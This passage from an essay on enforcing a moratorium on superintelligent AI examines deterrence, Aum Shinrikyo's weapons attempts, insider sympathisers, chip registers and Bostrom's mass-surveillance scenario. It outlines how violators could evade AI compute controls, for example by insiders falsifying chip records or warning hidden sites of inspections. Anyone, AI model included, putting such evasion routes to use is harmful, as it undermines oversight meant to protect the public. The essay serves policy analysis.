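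The few who did act would be hard to deter because a court can't threaten anything that matters as much to them as their goal. A company that breaks the law for money risks losing money, but someone who expects to save millions of lives or fulfil a prophecy may accept 20 years in prison. Some might even want the punishment as proof of their devotion. If success mattered 1,000 times as much to them as avoiding punishment, they would go ahead unless they thought inspectors had more than a 99.9% chance of stopping them in time.

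Bostrom concludes that deterrence would not be enough for sufficiently destructive technologies, even if every perpetrator were certain to be caught. This is true when they are caught only after the damage is done. But someone who cares only about the result has little reason to start a project that will probably fail, so good inspections and scarce chips could discourage people who would ignore a prison sentence.

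### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the best-documented case of a rich private group that wanted to cause mass death. It grew out of a yoga studio that Shoko Asahara founded in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, Asahara first predicted an apocalypse that his followers could help prevent, then one that only they would survive, and finally one that they should bring about. The turning point seems to have been the 1990 parliamentary election, in which the cult spent millions of dollars and won almost no votes.

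By 1995 Aum Shinrikyo had about 10,000 members in Japan. *The Aum Shinrikyo yoga cult* (Sopko and Edelman, 2013), a reposted 1995 statement by US Senate staff, put its worldwide membership at 40,000 to 60,000 and its assets at more than $1 billion. The group actively recruited scientists. The head of its biological weapons programme had done doctoral work in virology, and another senior member was a medical doctor.

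#### What worked and what failed

The cult's biological weapons failed completely. In 1990 it sprayed large amounts of what it hoped was botulinum toxin near two American naval bases, Narita airport, the Japanese parliament and the Imperial Palace, but nobody fell ill. Bleek summarises research estimating that the cult produced 450 tonnes of the liquid. A member who fell into a tank of it and nearly drowned showed no signs of poisoning. The cult probably never isolated the right bacterium from the soil it had collected.

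In 1993 it made 10 to 20 tonnes of anthrax slurry, but it used a vaccine strain that is harmless to humans, and again injured nobody. Two members said they had planned to make the strain deadly through genetic engineering, but this was almost certainly beyond their ability.

Sarin, a nerve gas, did work. On 27 June 1994 cult members drove a converted refrigerator truck into a residential area of Matsumoto and released it. Olson (1999), in *Aum Shinrikyo*, reports that their targets were three judges hearing a lawsuit. The attack killed eight people and injured about 660. On 20 March 1995 the cult released sarin on the Tokyo subway during the morning rush hour. That attack killed 13 people, and 6,226 reported injuries to the police, according to *The Tokyo subway sarin attack has long-term effects on survivors*.

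Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who led the main study of the cult's weapons, explained the difference in Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). Growing bacteria takes practical laboratory experience, whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe.

The Aum Shinrikyo cult also wanted nuclear weapons and bought land in Australia, where it hoped to find uranium, but it never came close to building a bomb. It could, however, buy good equipment for its sarin plant over the counter. Aum had money, scientists and the will to kill in both cases, so the availability of materials probably explains much of the difference between its nuclear and chemical programmes.

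#### What the police did

The police had several chances to stop Aum. In the summer of 1993, people living near its Tokyo headquarters complained about foul smells. Officials asked to see inside, but members refused. The next morning a mist began to rise from a cooling tower on the roof, and residents lodged 118 more complaints that day. *Bacillus anthracis Bioterrorism Incident, Kameido, Tokyo, 1993* says the authorities suspected the group of abductions but had not restricted it because they lacked strong evidence of a crime. The police took samples of the substance but did not test them until after the subway attack, almost two years later.

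Even this cult stopped its weapons work when it feared the police. In 1990 the police arrested three of its leaders over a fraudulent land purchase, without knowing that the cult was building a chemical weapons plant on the site. Expecting a raid, Aum dismantled its chemical and biological facilities. Global Security Newswire reports that although policing was generally lax, occasional police action made Aum shelve its weapons programmes several times. It restarted them each time. Bleek concludes that repeated failure did not discourage the cult, and that the lack of punishment for its earlier crimes made it bolder.

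Very few groups seem to combine Aum's resources with its wish to destroy. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* finds few attempts at bioterrorism of any kind, and only one successful attack with a highly dangerous pathogen. CNAS (2011), which published Danzig's study, compares the danger to Russian roulette, because most groups like Aum turn out to be harmless but a few do not. A moratorium on superintelligence might have more violators, since building it would also attract people who thought they were doing good.

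### Could such a group train a frontier model?

Training a frontier model in secret would be much harder than making sarin. If Aum had spent $1 billion entirely on chips at the 2025 price, it could have bought about 32,000 H100s, with nothing left for buildings, electricity or networking. In a year, they could have performed about 4 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly the minimum estimate for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so Aum would only have matched a model that already exists. The chips would have needed about 32 megawatts of power, which satellites have a good chance of detecting, and nobody would have sold them to Aum under a working moratorium.

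Violating the lowest proposed limit, 10^24 FLOP, takes only about $9 million worth of chips, less than 1% of Aum's reported assets. A training run of that size would not be dangerous today, but better algorithms could make it dangerous.

It is harder to judge whether violators would have the necessary skill. A large training run depends on practical experience, because thousands of chips have to work together for months and engineers learn how to fix problems by doing it. A small run based on published code and an existing model is closer to following written instructions. AI systems that could do research would also give violators expertise they lacked. That could matter a lot to a group like Aum, which attracted plenty of young scientists but failed when it tried to hire experienced chemical weapons engineers from Russia in 1994.

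A group secretly training an AI would have two advantages over one secretly making chemical or biological weapons. First, training gives constant feedback, since the computer measures the model's error at every step. Aum Shinrikyo got much less feedback. Bleek reports that the cult tested its botulinum liquid on mice, which showed no toxic effects, and sprayed it anyway. Such a test could show that the product had failed, but not which step had gone wrong. Second, a failed training run produces no smell or poison, so a patient group could try again for years without drawing complaints from neighbours.

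### Sympathisers on the inside

The only successful attack in the pathogen study took place in 2001, when someone mailed anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists, killing five people. US investigators attributed the letters to an insider, a government researcher who took the spores from his own laboratory. He died before he could stand trial, so no court tested the evidence. If the investigators were right, one man with laboratory access succeeded where Aum, despite its fortune, failed.

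Aum had sympathisers too. One of them seems to have provided its anthrax vaccine strain after the cult failed to steal bacteria from a laboratory. Members of Japan's armed forces reportedly warned the cult in March 1995 that the police were about to raid it, and the cult probably carried out the subway attack to disrupt that raid.

A sympathiser in an AI company could steal a trained model for a violator, who would then have much less work to do and need only a small fraction of the chips. A sympathiser among the inspectors could record missing chips as broken, warn people at a hidden site about an inspection, or approve a forbidden training run. Either might sincerely believe they were doing the right thing, as Daniel Ellsberg did when he leaked the Pentagon Papers.

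Suppose one inspector in 1,000 would secretly help a violator. An inspectorate with 2,000 staff would then have an 86% chance of employing at least one such inspector. If every decision needed two inspectors, and their managers paired them at random, there would be only a 0.1% chance that any of the 1,000 pairs contained two such inspectors. Joint American and Chinese teams would make collusion even harder. This protection would fail if inspectors could choose their partners, or if one official could change the chip register alone.

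Governments could also screen people who apply for sensitive jobs. Bostrom thinks that screening could noticeably reduce the danger from a new technology while only a small, identifiable group has access to it. Screening this group would also wrongly reject far fewer people than screening the whole population. A test that wrongly rejected 1% of 20,000 applicants would deny 200 people a particular job, which is unjust, but the harm is limited. Screening should look for signs that someone would break the rules, such as past theft of secrets. An applicant who thinks the moratorium is a mistake may still be an honest inspector.

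### What denial would cost

If some violators ignore punishment and a few sympathisers always slip through, a moratorium has to rely on denial. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that this can keep working as dangerous runs shrink. A register tracks each chip individually, so it still works for clusters too small for satellite searches to find. But as runs shrink, more people would be able to violate the ban, making enforcement more expensive, and thieves would need to steal fewer chips.

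Bostrom argues that restricting materials is an excellent defence when a weapon needs something rare, but useless when the ingredients are already everywhere, like the glass and batteries in his story. AI chips are currently more like plutonium, because only a few factories make them. But if a consumer graphics card could train a dangerous model, the necessary hardware would already be widespread.

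#### The price of watching everyone

Bostrom describes what a government might do in that case. Everyone would wear a "freedom tag" (a deliberately Orwellian name) around the neck, with cameras and microphones that recorded everything they did. AI would analyse the recordings, and if it detected something suspicious, an officer would watch the live video and could send a drone or the police. People could take the tag off only in places with enough other sensors, which would include most buildings.

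He calculates that this would cost less than 1% of world output if the price fell to about $140 per person per year, but he doesn't claim that anyone could do it for that price now. At that price, watching all 8.3 billion people would cost almost $1.2 trillion a year. That is almost twice what it would cost to buy the world's entire stock of AI chips, which is equivalent to 20.2 million H100s and would cost about $630 billion at the 2025 price of an H100. Even very thorough monitoring of chips should therefore be far cheaper than watching people, as long as chips remain the bottleneck.

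The financial cost would matter less than the political dangers. Bostrom warns that such a system could protect dictators from rebellion and let an intolerant majority persecute people with unusual beliefs or ways of life. A world government strong enough to impose it everywhere might fall under the control of a harmful ideology that nobody could then remove. He also expects that if terrorists destroyed a few cities, there would be strong public support for locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

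Bostrom does not judge whether the benefits outweigh these dangers. But he argues that waiting for a clear threat could be too late, since a surveillance system would take years to build and a dangerous discovery might leave only days to respond. Governments could build the system in advance and leave it mostly switched off. He admits that this would make "turnkey totalitarianism" possible, and a later government might switch the system fully on.

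Control of chips would be much less intrusive, because few people own data centres. Whoever issued the licences could still abuse that power by cutting off a rival company or an opposition newspaper, or by quietly exempting a military project. The research restrictions in the MIRI draft would be more intrusive, because they would limit what scientists may study. Bostrom suggests requiring several independent parties to approve any use of a surveillance system, and showing each official only the information they need. Chip licensing could follow the same rules, although a government determined to take full control might ignore them.

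Governments would have a strong reason to start with hardware. The more successfully they controlled chips and slowed research into training AI with fewer of them, the longer they could avoid watching everyone. If they waited until ordinary computers could train superintelligent AI, they might have to choose between mass surveillance and giving up the ban.

### Settling for delay

Supporters of a moratorium mostly want enough time to learn how to build superintelligence safely, and some risk each year may be acceptable to gain that time. The case for watching everyone assumes instead that a moratorium has to prevent superintelligence forever.

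If the chance of a successful violation were 40% a year, a success would become more likely than not after about 16 months. At 5% a year, that would take 13.5 years, and at 1%, 69 years. If alignment research needed 20 years, the chance of no successful violation in that time would be 82% at 1% a year, but only 36% at 5%.

In practice the risk would probably rise as algorithms improved. If it started at 0.5% a year and doubled every three years, the total risk over 12 years would be about 20%, and half of that would come in the last three years. Ending the moratorium after nine years, if researchers were ready, would avoid much of the danger. If they weren't ready, each extension would be riskier than the one before.

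Bostrom thinks buying a little time can help even if someone will eventually develop every dangerous technology. A delay of one month could matter if the technology creates a risk every month until people have a defence against it. He favours slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones, so that the defences are ready first. But delay alone does not solve the problem if attackers have a permanent advantage.

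A moratorium meant only to delay superintelligent AI could do without the most oppressive measures. Strict chip controls and well-guarded inspectorates might be enough to reduce the yearly risk of failure from 5% to 1%, while getting it close to zero might take the freedom tags. A government that expected the ban to last 15 years could reasonably accept a 1% yearly risk, or about a 14% chance of failure over the whole period, and spend the money it saved on safety research. It could also better answer people who think delay will cause deaths, because it could tell them what would have to happen for the ban to end.
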